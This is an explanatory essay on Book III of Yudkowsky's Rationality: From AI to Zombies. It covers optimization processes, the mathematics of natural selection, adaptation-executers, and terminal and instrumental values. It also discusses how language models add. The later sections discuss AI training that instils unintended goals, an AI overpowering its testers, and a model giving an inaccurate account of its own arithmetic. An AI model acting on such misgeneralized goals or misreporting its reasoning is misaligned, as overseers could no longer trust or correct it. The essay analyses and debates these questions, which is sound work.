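# "The Machine in the Ghost": Book III of Yudkowsky's Rationality: From AI to Zombies

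## The book and its idea of an optimization process

*The Machine in the Ghost* is the third of the six books in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the risks of advanced AI, published it in 2015. Book III covers three things that seem to have a mind behind them: the designs of living creatures, goal-directed behaviour, and the way words sort the world into kinds. Yudkowsky wrote the essays as blog posts, mostly in 2007 and 2008, for the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and for LessWrong, a community site Yudkowsky founded.

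The website Read the Sequences, which carries the full text, lists fifty essays in three sequences: "The Simple Math of Evolution" (twelve essays), "Fragile Purposes" (ten) and "A Human's Guide to Words" (twenty-eight). An introduction and a short interlude come before them, and a long explanation of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, comes after. The first two of the six books have also been published in print. Book III is available in the ebook and on the web.

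Rob Bensinger's opening piece, "Minds: An Introduction", explains the title. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", the view that a mind is separate from the body it inhabits. Bensinger argues that people who reject this view often still talk about desires and purposes as though they were independent of any mechanism. The title of Book III reverses Ryle's phrase because the book is about finding the mechanism behind whatever seems ghostly. If there appears to be a ghost, Bensinger writes, "that appearance is itself the hidden work of a machine." The book compares human minds with evolution and AI, which both seem purposeful but aren't human. Bensinger also connects the book to the problem now called alignment, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky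 called research on this problem "Friendly AI".

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, reviewed the six books together in *Rifts in Rationality*, without singling out the third. He disclosed that he had given money to MIRI. He judged many of the insights "not original" and traced them to economics, psychology and decision theory, but thought them useful even to readers who reject the arguments about AI. He came closest to Book III when he summarised Yudkowsky's view that human values are an accident of selection. On this view, an artificial mind would compute the same value of π as we do but would have no particular reason to want what we want. John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, called Yudkowsky "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" whose writing has "the arrogance of the autodidact".

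### Foreseeing the end without the steps

The central idea of the book comes from a puzzle about prediction. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he can only guess at the best move, and he would make the same guess for either player. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player, which means he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

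His second case is a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city, with a local friend at the wheel. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is sure of arriving, and would be just as sure if the friend's house were in another district. An astronomer predicting the planets' future positions has to start from their present positions and run a model forward. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight and knows the city well enough to get there.

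An optimization process makes such foresight possible. Yudkowsky uses the term for any process that steers outcomes into a small, specified part of what is possible, whether or not it has a mind. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he uses a car to show how small that part is. Randomly shuffling the car's atoms would almost certainly not produce anything that travels, not even a cart. Judged by the goal of travelling, the car is therefore a very improbable object, and an optimization process makes such objects probable. Human designers are one example and natural selection is another. A third, which is neither a mind nor evolution, is an imaginary device he calls the Outcome Pump. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that writing a story about something similar freed him from thinking of all minds as variations on the human one.

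Yudkowsky has also put a number on the idea. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and compare that count with the total:

power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits of optimization power, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The figure depends on how one ranks outcomes and counts possibilities, and a ranking drawn up after the event could make any outcome look like the target. Yudkowsky also grants that neither humans nor evolution have consistent preferences, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

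This definition may be too wide, because it might include a pinball machine, which brings every ball to the bottom along a path nobody can predict. One answer is that the odds of each bounce, left or right, are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom. An onlooker can't predict that Kasparov will win from their odds on each move, because they would give the same odds for his opponent, Mr. G. The prediction has to come from a belief about Kasparov's aim and skill. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the distinction depend partly on what the observer knows, because someone who could compute Kasparov's brain cell by cell would not need to mention what he was trying to do.

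### Brains, evolution and what might come next

"The Power of Intelligence", the interlude before the three sequences, is about how much optimization a brain can do. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate this because the word "intelligence" makes them think of book learning, as in the chess master who cannot get a date or the professor who is lost outside the university. They say that success also takes charisma, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that charisma comes from the brain too, and that intelligence produced guns. He then retells human prehistory from the viewpoint of an observer who knows only teeth, shells and venom. Soft creatures without claws enter an arms race that is hundreds of millions of years old. They cannot heat anything enough to melt metal, and their fingers are far too big to handle DNA, so the observer would have dismissed them. Yudkowsky is responding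 to the doubt that an AI could do much without a robot body.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that humans are also unusually good at throwing and long-distance running, but this does little to weaken his argument that intelligence is powerful. Another reader raised a stronger objection by asking whether everything that happens in a brain counts as intelligence. If charisma, toolmaking and the invention of money all count, saying that intelligence is powerful is close to saying that humans are powerful, and it leaves open which human abilities a machine would need.

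*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* also compares optimization processes by speed. Yudkowsky writes that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In his account, most animal brains hardly counted as optimizers, because what a cat learns dies with the cat, and a beaver builds dams but could never work out how to build a hive. Humans can make all sorts of things, and they pass on their skills through language and writing, so those skills accumulate.

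Yudkowsky then distinguishes the things that get improved from the process that improves them. Natural selection changes genes, but genes very rarely change how selection works. Sex is one of the few exceptions, and biologists date whole epochs by such events. Science likewise builds on earlier science, while the human brain that does the work has stayed the same since farming began. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no such fixed layer, because each improvement would be to the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky infers that its progress over time would look nothing like the Earth's history so far. He answers the worry that each further step might take exponentially more effort by arguing that selection applied roughly constant pressure to the human line and did not need exponentially more time for each gain. He calls all this "mere analogic reasoning", good for qualitative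 predictions at best.

The essay is also a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where Hanson replies to it. In Miller's summary, Hanson doubts that one very clever machine would out-innovate Intel, Apple and Google, because innovation is slow and collaborative and takes enormous resources. Miller counters that the owners of an Einstein-level program could run millions of copies. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. This is a better question than the one about evolution, since measurements of actual AI systems could help answer it.

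Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes a later argument, that AI training will repeat human history and produce a sudden burst of general ability in which existing alignment methods fail. Pope thinks the human leap happened because humans became able to pass on learning through culture, and that AI development has no equivalent cause. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, compared with one round of genetic selection. In most animals, this learning is lost at death. If human culture preserved even one part in 10,000, about 100,000 updates would survive each generation, and culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks that understates the brain, but nobody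 has a common unit for comparing the two.

He adds that AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than running a slow outer process over billions of steps of inner learning and then deleting the learner. Researchers once tried a two-level method that spent 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, but others later got about the same performance with nearly all of that computation removed. Developers therefore have no billionfold reserve to unlock.

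Yudkowsky had already noted in his essay that what a cat learns is lost when it dies, and Pope starts from the same fact. They disagree about what follows from it. Pope argues that culture alone would make a human leap nearly certain, whether or not there is a general law of sudden takeoffs, so the leap is no evidence for the law.

One reply disputes the biology, arguing that animals had other channels between generations long before speech, including imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals, inherited microbes and the dams that young beavers grow up behind. About a tenth of the neurons in certain regions of the monkey cortex respond alike to doing an action and seeing it done, which looks like extensive circuitry for copying. If a vast gain was available to any species that could transmit learning, it is odd that so many had the means and never got that gain. Perhaps what changed was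 that culture became a second evolutionary search, in which ideas replicate. In that case a small trigger set off a large jump, and nobody understands it well enough to rule out a counterpart in AI. Defenders of Pope answer that these channels are much weaker than language, because copying a movement does not convey why it works, and it is hard to improve on something without knowing that. On their view, improvements were lost with each generation, even though some learning survived.

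A different reply uses Pope's own mechanism to argue against him. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, loses whatever it is taught in one conversation when a new one begins, rather like the cat. An AI system that kept what it learned in use, across millions of conversations, might find a reserve of the kind Pope says is missing, although nobody knows how large it would be.

Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply, either through AI systems that seek out their own training data or through AI systems that do AI research, with an upward kink around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the second process is already under way, though human researchers are still part of it. Yudkowsky's inference about self-improvement therefore survives the objection, but it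 has to rest on evidence about AI, and human evolution supports it much less than the essay suggests.

### No one inside to read the program

If minds are optimization processes, somebody who builds one has to build all of it. In *Ghosts in the Machine* Yudkowsky takes up a common first reaction to Friendly AI, that a machine able to edit its own code will simply delete any constraints its makers put there. He argues that the decision to delete them would have to come from the program itself, because the computer contains nothing else that could make it. People imagine a little person inside the computer who reads the program as a set of instructions and decides whether to follow them.

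His examples are beginners' mistakes. Some students filled their Pascal programs with comments telling the computer what they needed it to do. Another typed in a recipe for oatmeal cookies, starting with the oven temperature. A third wrote a program that printed the totals before computing them, got zeroes, and complained that the computer should put the steps in the right order because that order was logical. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than its programmers could, but each of its moves resulted from a chain of causes that began in their code, not merely from the move being good.

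There is still no ghost in today's systems, so the argument about deletion holds for them as well. If a model stops obeying a constraint, something in its training or its inputs made it do so. Yudkowsky's claim that you cannot tell a machine to be a good chess player, and that it will miss everything obvious to you unless you know how to make it see, has held up less well. Language models take instructions in plain English and catch much of what is obvious to their users, though their makers did not know how to build that ability by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that people do not program these models directly and that the models learn their own strategies from data.

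### Artificial addition, and networks that add

The next essay, *Artificial Addition* (November 2007), bears directly on whether that can work. It describes a world in which people add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators are giant tables of facts that experts type in by hand, covering numbers up to one hundred, so asking for two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. People propose storing more facts, letting the machine learn from sets of apples or read the Web, evolving it, or scanning a brain. Others would wait for computers as powerful as a brain, which they use Moore's law to predict for a particular early morning in 2031. One enthusiast proposes neural networks because you can train them to do things "without knowing how they do them".

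Yudkowsky argues that each proposal tries to work around a missing insight, what addition *is*, and that such workarounds fail. He compares working without the insight to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. His real-world example is a family of logics that researchers kept patching to handle ordinary reasoning, such as concluding that a ringing burglar alarm probably meant a burglar, then that it probably didn't because there was also a small earthquake. Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, which represent how causes and evidence bear on one another, showed why those logics had the wrong properties and what to use instead.

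*The world where LLMs are possible*, a July 2023 LessWrong post, makes the natural complaint that one of the remedies Yudkowsky mocked, learning from the Web, has worked. The post attributes his error to the comparison with arithmetic. Learning addition through language is a detour because language isn't part of arithmetic, but language is part of intelligence and may be a good way to reach the rest of it. Yudkowsky had presumably thought of intelligence as something simpler, a core principle from which language and the other abilities would follow.

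But one can also put the parable to a literal test, because networks have since learned to add and researchers have looked inside. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three mid-sized language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% right. Inside them, each number has roughly the shape of a helix: one component grows in a straight line with the number, and others go round in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In symbols, the internal state for a number *a* is approximately

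C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with one cosine and one sine for each period T,

where C is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model. To add, the model turns the circles like the hands of a clock. Take 36 + 59 on the circle of period 10. The first number sits at six tenths of a turn and the second at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5, and the answer ends in 5. The other circles and the straight line fix the rest.

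To check whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of the three, GPT-J, on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own complete state and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose statistical summary with as many terms as the helix. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix for addition. The helix did worse than the summary on three of the five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note a rival account, in which models add using a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons.

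Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, looks like a bit of both. Given 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Combining the two gives 95. The lookup is a memorised table, like those in the parable's calculators, but it is tiny and the model uses it in very different tasks. The same component becomes active when the model predicts times in a column of astronomical measurements, or works out the year of a journal from its volume number. When researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

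*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split between computing rough size and computing the exact remainder, and found that it depended on earlier training on text. Models that learned addition from scratch computed only the rough size and were less accurate. Giving an untrained model the number representations of a text-trained one fixed this. Training on text may not be the only route to the method, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition alone, the way the software splits numbers into pieces determines whether the circular structure appears.

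Yudkowsky wrote that a processor can add large numbers because it treats them as ordered structures and not as opaque labels. He was right that an adder needs such a structure, and the networks that add have one too. He was wrong that a person has to find it first, since the networks learned it in training and researchers explained it afterwards. But Anthropic's researchers write that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Whether that matters depends on how much harm a miss would do. A commenter under *Artificial Addition* compared general AI to William Tell's shot at the apple, where a near miss could be worse than no shot, and the work on addition doesn't settle whether that is so.

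Asking the model how it reached an answer isn't a reliable way to find out either. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the model had used a different one.

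## How natural selection works, and why its products do not want what it selected for

Natural selection was the first optimization process, and it produced all the others that Yudkowsky discusses. He begins *An Alien God* by observing that foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, yet rabbits look well designed to evade foxes. Nobody building a toaster adds one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. If living things were designed, a crowd of quarrelling gods would fit the evidence better than a single one.

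Each breeding population evolves separately. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two processes. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies its relatives carry. A gene that makes its bearer give up one unit of food so that a brother gains three can spread, because the brother has an even chance of carrying the gene too.

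Natural selection has no foresight. In the human eye, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and back out through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would turn the retina round, but no single mutation can do that, and an animal with a half-turned retina is blind, even if the finished version would be better. Natural selection has no kindness either. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. A painless death wouldn't affect how well their genes spread, so selection doesn't favour it.

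### How fast a gene spreads

Yudkowsky's next essay, "The Wonder of Evolution", argues that the marvel is that selection works at all, and that people who admire its skill have misunderstood it. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the numbers. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearers 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, in a population of size N. Then

chance that the mutation ever becomes universal ≈ 2s

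generations it needs, if it does ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3% advantage (s = 0.03), which is large for a mutation, has a 6% chance of taking over. Otherwise it dies out, usually while it is still rare, because its few bearers happen to leave no descendants who carry it. Taking over a population of 100,000 requires about 768 generations, or some 19,000 years for a species with 25-year generations. Population size has little effect on this time, which rises only to 875 generations for 500,000 individuals. The size of the advantage has a large effect, and a mutation with a 1% advantage needs 2,763 generations to take over a population of a million.

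The formula for the chance is an approximation for small advantages and large populations. A reader of LessWrong's rerun of *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* supplied a fuller one, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which gives 5.8% for the case above. Under the fuller formula, a mutation with no effect has a chance of one in 2N, or one in 200,000 here. A 3% advantage therefore makes the chance more than ten thousand times higher, but the mutation still usually fails.

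A beneficial mutation can take longer to arrive than to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million the same mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations. If it has a 6% chance of taking over each time, the successful one would take about 1,700 generations to arrive and then about 920 to spread. Designs with several parts take even longer, because in practice a gene that depends on others can spread only once those others are common. If gene B gives a 5% advantage only alongside gene A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of taking over is 0.1%.

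### Why companies do not evolve in this sense

People often say that anything which competes and reproduces will evolve. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* Yudkowsky asks how much evolution they expect, and answers with an equation named after George Price:

Δz = cov(v, z)

Here z is some characteristic, v is relative fitness (an individual's number of offspring divided by the average), and Δz is the change in the average of z over one generation. The covariance is large only if individuals differ in the characteristic, differ in reproduction, and the two differences are correlated. If half the population has the gene with the 3% advantage, the covariance is 0.0074, so the gene's share rises from 50% to 50.74%. If only 1% have it, the share rises to just 1.03%, because there is so little variation in the population.

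In this simple form the equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents. Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off other companies, but the offspring don't resemble their parents closely enough, because much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can never build on more than about four generations of results. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases, so an improvement can last long enough for another to build on it. People think up most of the complex features of companies, and bankruptcy only weeds out some of the results.

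The other example is self-replicating machines of molecular size, which some people feared would evolve out of control. If their makers encrypt the copying instructions so that any single error scrambles all of them, almost no heritable variation remains. Such machines would also run out of material after a few generations. The essay ends with a list of requirements: replication, variation in both characteristics and reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance over long periods, frequent births, and many repetitions of all this. The biologist Richard Lewontin required much less. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique of the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, lists his three conditions as variation, heritability, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on the varying traits.

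Complex adaptations do require everything on the longer list, but selection can do harm without producing any. One commenter imagined replicating machines with a circuit that controls when they stop copying themselves. A single copying error that broke the circuit would start a runaway lineage, so one step of selection would be enough to do harm. Another reader suggested that business plans evolve even if companies don't, since firms copy each other's ideas. Business plans are a better candidate than companies, though people copy ideas far less exactly than cells copy DNA.

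### Genes that harm their species

Because the equation uses relative fitness, a gene can spread while its species declines. *Evolving to Extinction* describes a gene on the Y chromosome of some mice that makes males father only sons. These males pass the chromosome to all their offspring instead of half, so the gene is copied twice as often as the ordinary version. Females become rare, but carriers are as likely to find a mate as other males, so the gene keeps its advantage until no females remain.

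He seems to have picked the wrong animal, because the well-known cheating gene complex in house mice is on chromosome 17, which isn't a sex chromosome, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. Between 90% and 100% of a male carrier's offspring inherit it, but two copies kill or sterilise a mouse, and at most about 30% of a population carries it. The mechanism he describes exists in two species of mosquito. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* also mentions a wild fruit-fly population in Washington State that crashed when a gene on the other sex chromosome, the X, left it with only females.

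W. D. Hamilton showed mathematically that a strong distorter of this kind quickly drives a population extinct. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* explains that this seldom happens because other genes evolve to suppress the distorter and because the distorter often harms its carriers. Selection also favours parents who produce the rarer sex. Every child has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex have more children on average. Yudkowsky uses this argument to explain why boys and girls are born in roughly equal numbers, although a species could grow faster with fewer males.

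### Group selection and the flour beetles

Before 1966 some serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Foxes that breed freely leave more cubs than foxes that don't, so the theory relied on whole groups competing. Groups that showed restraint would survive famines and send out colonists. Yudkowsky replies that this is possible but very difficult, because the rabbits that restrained foxes leave uneaten go to the cubs of the greedy ones. Restraint can spread only if

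C / B < F_ST

where C is its cost to the animal that shows it, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are, compared with the population at large. If restraint costs 3 units and brings neighbours 10, their relatedness has to exceed 0.3.

He also cites a simulation with assumptions that favor altruism. In it, altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the dead. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If groups have 50 members, or altruism lowers fitness by 6%, selfishness takes over completely. If altruism lowers fitness by more than 10%, it survives only in groups of about five. Field observations settled the question by showing that predators breed without restraint and their populations crash.

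The biologist Michael Wade later created the conditions artificially, by repeatedly selecting groups of flour beetles that had few adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than breeding less. He uses this to show how a wish for harmony had misled the group selectionists, since anyone predicting neutrally what would keep numbers low would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

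Wade's 1976 paper supports only part of this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that in its table the beetles selected for small groups ate *fewer* eggs and larvae than the unselected ones, and that he could find nothing about female larvae. But the table averages several populations, and Wade explains that they responded differently. Some were more cannibalistic than the unselected beetles, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) also reports more cannibalism in groups selected for small size. So the selection produced cannibalism, but it also produced lower fertility, which is close to what the group selectionists had hoped for. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds in a weaker form, because selecting for an outcome doesn't determine the means.

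The experiment is also good evidence that group selection can be powerful. Goldsby and colleagues note that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory work and found an effect in every experiment. Boots, Childs and colleagues (2021) restricted how far Indian meal moth larvae could move, and the moths evolved to be less cannibalistic, as the condition above predicts when neighbours are relatives.

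Laboratories can, however, create conditions for group selection that are rare in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists these as small groups, close relatives, little migration and the extinction of whole groups, and adds that most biologists think the combination is too rare to explain much cooperation. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, published by Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people use the term "group selection" for several different things. Yudkowsky acknowledged the modern theory of selection at several levels, and his conclusion about the foxes still holds, but it doesn't extend to every claim about group selection.

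"Fake Optimization Criteria" generalises the biologists' mistake into a warning against choosing an outcome first and then claiming that it follows from a criterion that doesn't favour it. LessWrong's page on evolution recommends studying the subject as practice, because natural selection has a single clear criterion and people still get its results wrong.

### Creatures that carry out old adaptations

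Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could have found, and people still like these tastes even though the liking often harms them. Yudkowsky takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides the idea that organisms are adaptation-executers, which act on traits that spread genes in the past without aiming to spread genes. A taste bud is a chemical sensor connected to circuits that make an animal want more of what it has just eaten. The sensor doesn't contain the history that explains it, just as a screwdriver doesn't contain its designer's intentions and won't reshape itself to fit a different screw.

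A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. In "Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization", Yudkowsky applies the term to sweets and to video games, which some people have played until they died. He notes that companies profit by finding ever stronger superstimuli.

The sequence's best evidence that the adaptations are old is a 1989 study of grief by Charles Crawford and colleagues. They asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of various ages and judge which would cause parents the greatest loss. Expected grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence, then fell. It correlated at 0.64 with the number of future children a Canadian of each age could expect, and at 0.92 with the same number for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. If parents were calculating reproductive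 value, even unconsciously, the Canadian figures should have fitted better. Yudkowsky concludes that parents grieve for the child, and that reproduction explains only how such grief came to exist. The evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because the deaths were imagined and two smooth curves easily correlate.

Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Selection couldn't give earlier brains a goal they couldn't represent, so it left them with many separate desires, for food, sex, friendship, status and much else, each of which had once helped genes to spread. People now value these things for their own sake.

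One reader objected in 2007 that this confuses *how* with *why*. The reader argued that the chess computer Deep Blue only executes instructions, but that doing so is how it pursues a winning position. In the same way, organisms maximise their *expected* fitness by executing adaptations, and they fail when the world no longer matches the expectations built into them. Other readers answered that Deep Blue represents the value of a position and compares moves by it, while almost no animal represents its fitness. They added that if a person who decides never to have children counts as maximising expected fitness, the theory can explain any behaviour. The objector is right that biologists can usefully treat animals as if they sought offspring. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Someone who wanted descendants would stop using contraception on learning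 what it does, but most people who use it already know.

### What evolution suggests about the goals of AI systems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, build on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue by analogy with evolution that training may give an AI goals other than those it was trained for, as selection gave humans wants other than fitness. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs score well. Many different internal motives could produce the same good outputs, and training keeps whichever it happens to find. While the system has few options, the difference may not show. Once it can create new options, it may satisfy its motives in ways its makers never wanted, much as people who liked ripe fruit invented sweeteners with no calories.

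The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers do aim to build systems that will pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can correct particular behaviour during training, inspect some of what happens inside the network, and train against a desire for power, which natural selection often favoured. They can also include in the training data the equivalent of ice cream, which our ancestors' taste buds never encountered.

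This is a serious weakness in the analogy if it is supposed to show that misaligned goals are *likely*. Rob Bensinger and Max Harms, both of MIRI, have defended the book's case against its critics. The defence uses the human case only as an example of a process that selected hard for one thing and produced minds that want others, so AI training doesn't have to resemble evolution closely. People can also want a system to behave well in new situations without knowing how to achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no safe test can reproduce the situation in which an AI could actually overpower the people testing it. This is a real limit on what testing can show, but it doesn't establish that good behaviour in tests would fail to carry over to that situation.

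Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, objects to an earlier step in the analogy. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself the thing selected. Selection favoured traits such as enjoying sex, liking sweet food and caring for children, and people still have them. In his view, then, contraception isn't a case of minds abandoning the goal they were shaped for. He thinks the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that traits instilled early persist as a mind becomes more capable.

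Yudkowsky himself made a similar point about elephants and wasps, that evolution has no mind and so cannot have goals. This makes "humans betrayed evolution" a poor premise. But AI developers do have intentions, and their training may favour traits they didn't intend. If people reward answers they like, the resulting system may try to be honest, or it may try to please. Sotala's correction therefore leaves open which traits training instils and how widely they generalise, and experiments on AI systems provide more direct evidence about this than human prehistory does.

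The results so far are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

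In that last result, as with the taste bud, the response seems fitted to the conditions that produced it. The success with advice supports MacAskill, since developers can look for training that carries over and drop what doesn't, which natural selection could not do. But this method isn't dependable yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

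## How goals are stated, and how they go wrong

Anyone who wants to train an AI to pursue a goal first has to say what the goal is. The later essays of "Fragile Purposes" explain why this is hard. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* begins with someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for some. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, so the shopper takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

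The keys were an instrumental value, something a person wants only because they expect it to lead to something else they want. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. English uses "want" for both, as in wanting to keep a sister alive and wanting to give her penicillin, so Yudkowsky sets out the difference mathematically.

An idealised decision-maker needs a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action A is

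EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O|A), added up over all outcomes O

where U(O) is the utility of an outcome and P(O|A) is its probability if the decision-maker does A. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If her brother then learns that she is severely allergic, and that penicillin would cut her chance of surviving to 5%, the expected utility of giving it falls to 0.05. Withholding it is still 0.3, so he withholds it. He no longer wants her to have penicillin because his belief about its effect has changed, though the utilities are still 1 and 0.

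Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. Instrumental values appear only when a planner breaks a problem into steps, first looking for a state B that usually leads to the goal and then for a way to reach B. They save computation, and a sensible planner drops them when B wouldn't lead to the goal. For example, getting into the car usually helps you go shopping, but not if you get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

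Yudkowsky uses the distinction against the claim that everyone is selfish. In his example, a philosopher says that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. When someone mentions a mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this a "type error", the programmer's term for using one kind of quantity where another belongs. The original claim was about the utility of outcomes, but the reply is about the expected utility of actions. Every decision-maker in the model takes the action with the highest expected utility, so we can't tell from the reply which outcomes the mother cared about. It is a similar mistake to think that a creature that wanted only to spread its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. It would eat as a means to its goal, just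 as the shopper opens the car door.

Real people don't separate ends from means so clearly. Banning guns and saving lives can both feel like things they should do, although the first matters to most people only because of its effects. Opponents who disagree about those effects may each decide that the other has monstrous values. Nobody can simply list their terminal values, and Yudkowsky thinks people can discover them only through slow and error-prone questioning.

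### Rules with exceptions, and means that outlive their ends

Simple generalizations have exceptions. Apples are good to eat unless they are rotten, and humans have ten fingers unless they have lost some. *Leaky Generalizations* applies this point to rules about what to do. Yudkowsky imagines a million dollars in a box attached to a machine with a dozen keys. Some sequences of key presses open the box, and others burn the money. Someone who understands the machine can write a short program that sorts the good sequences from the bad, but the program has to describe the machine. A table of every sequence would mention only the keys, but it would need almost three million entries for sequences of just six presses. No description is both short and limited to the keys. For example, pressing most keys three times may open the box, while one key burns the money at the first touch.

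The keys stand for actions, the machine for the world, and the money and the fire for what people value. A rule about actions can therefore have endless exceptions even if the value behind it is simple. Yudkowsky counts every death as bad, including Hitler's, but shooting Hitler could still be right because of the lives it would save. He grants that terminal values might be complicated too, but says this needs a separate argument.

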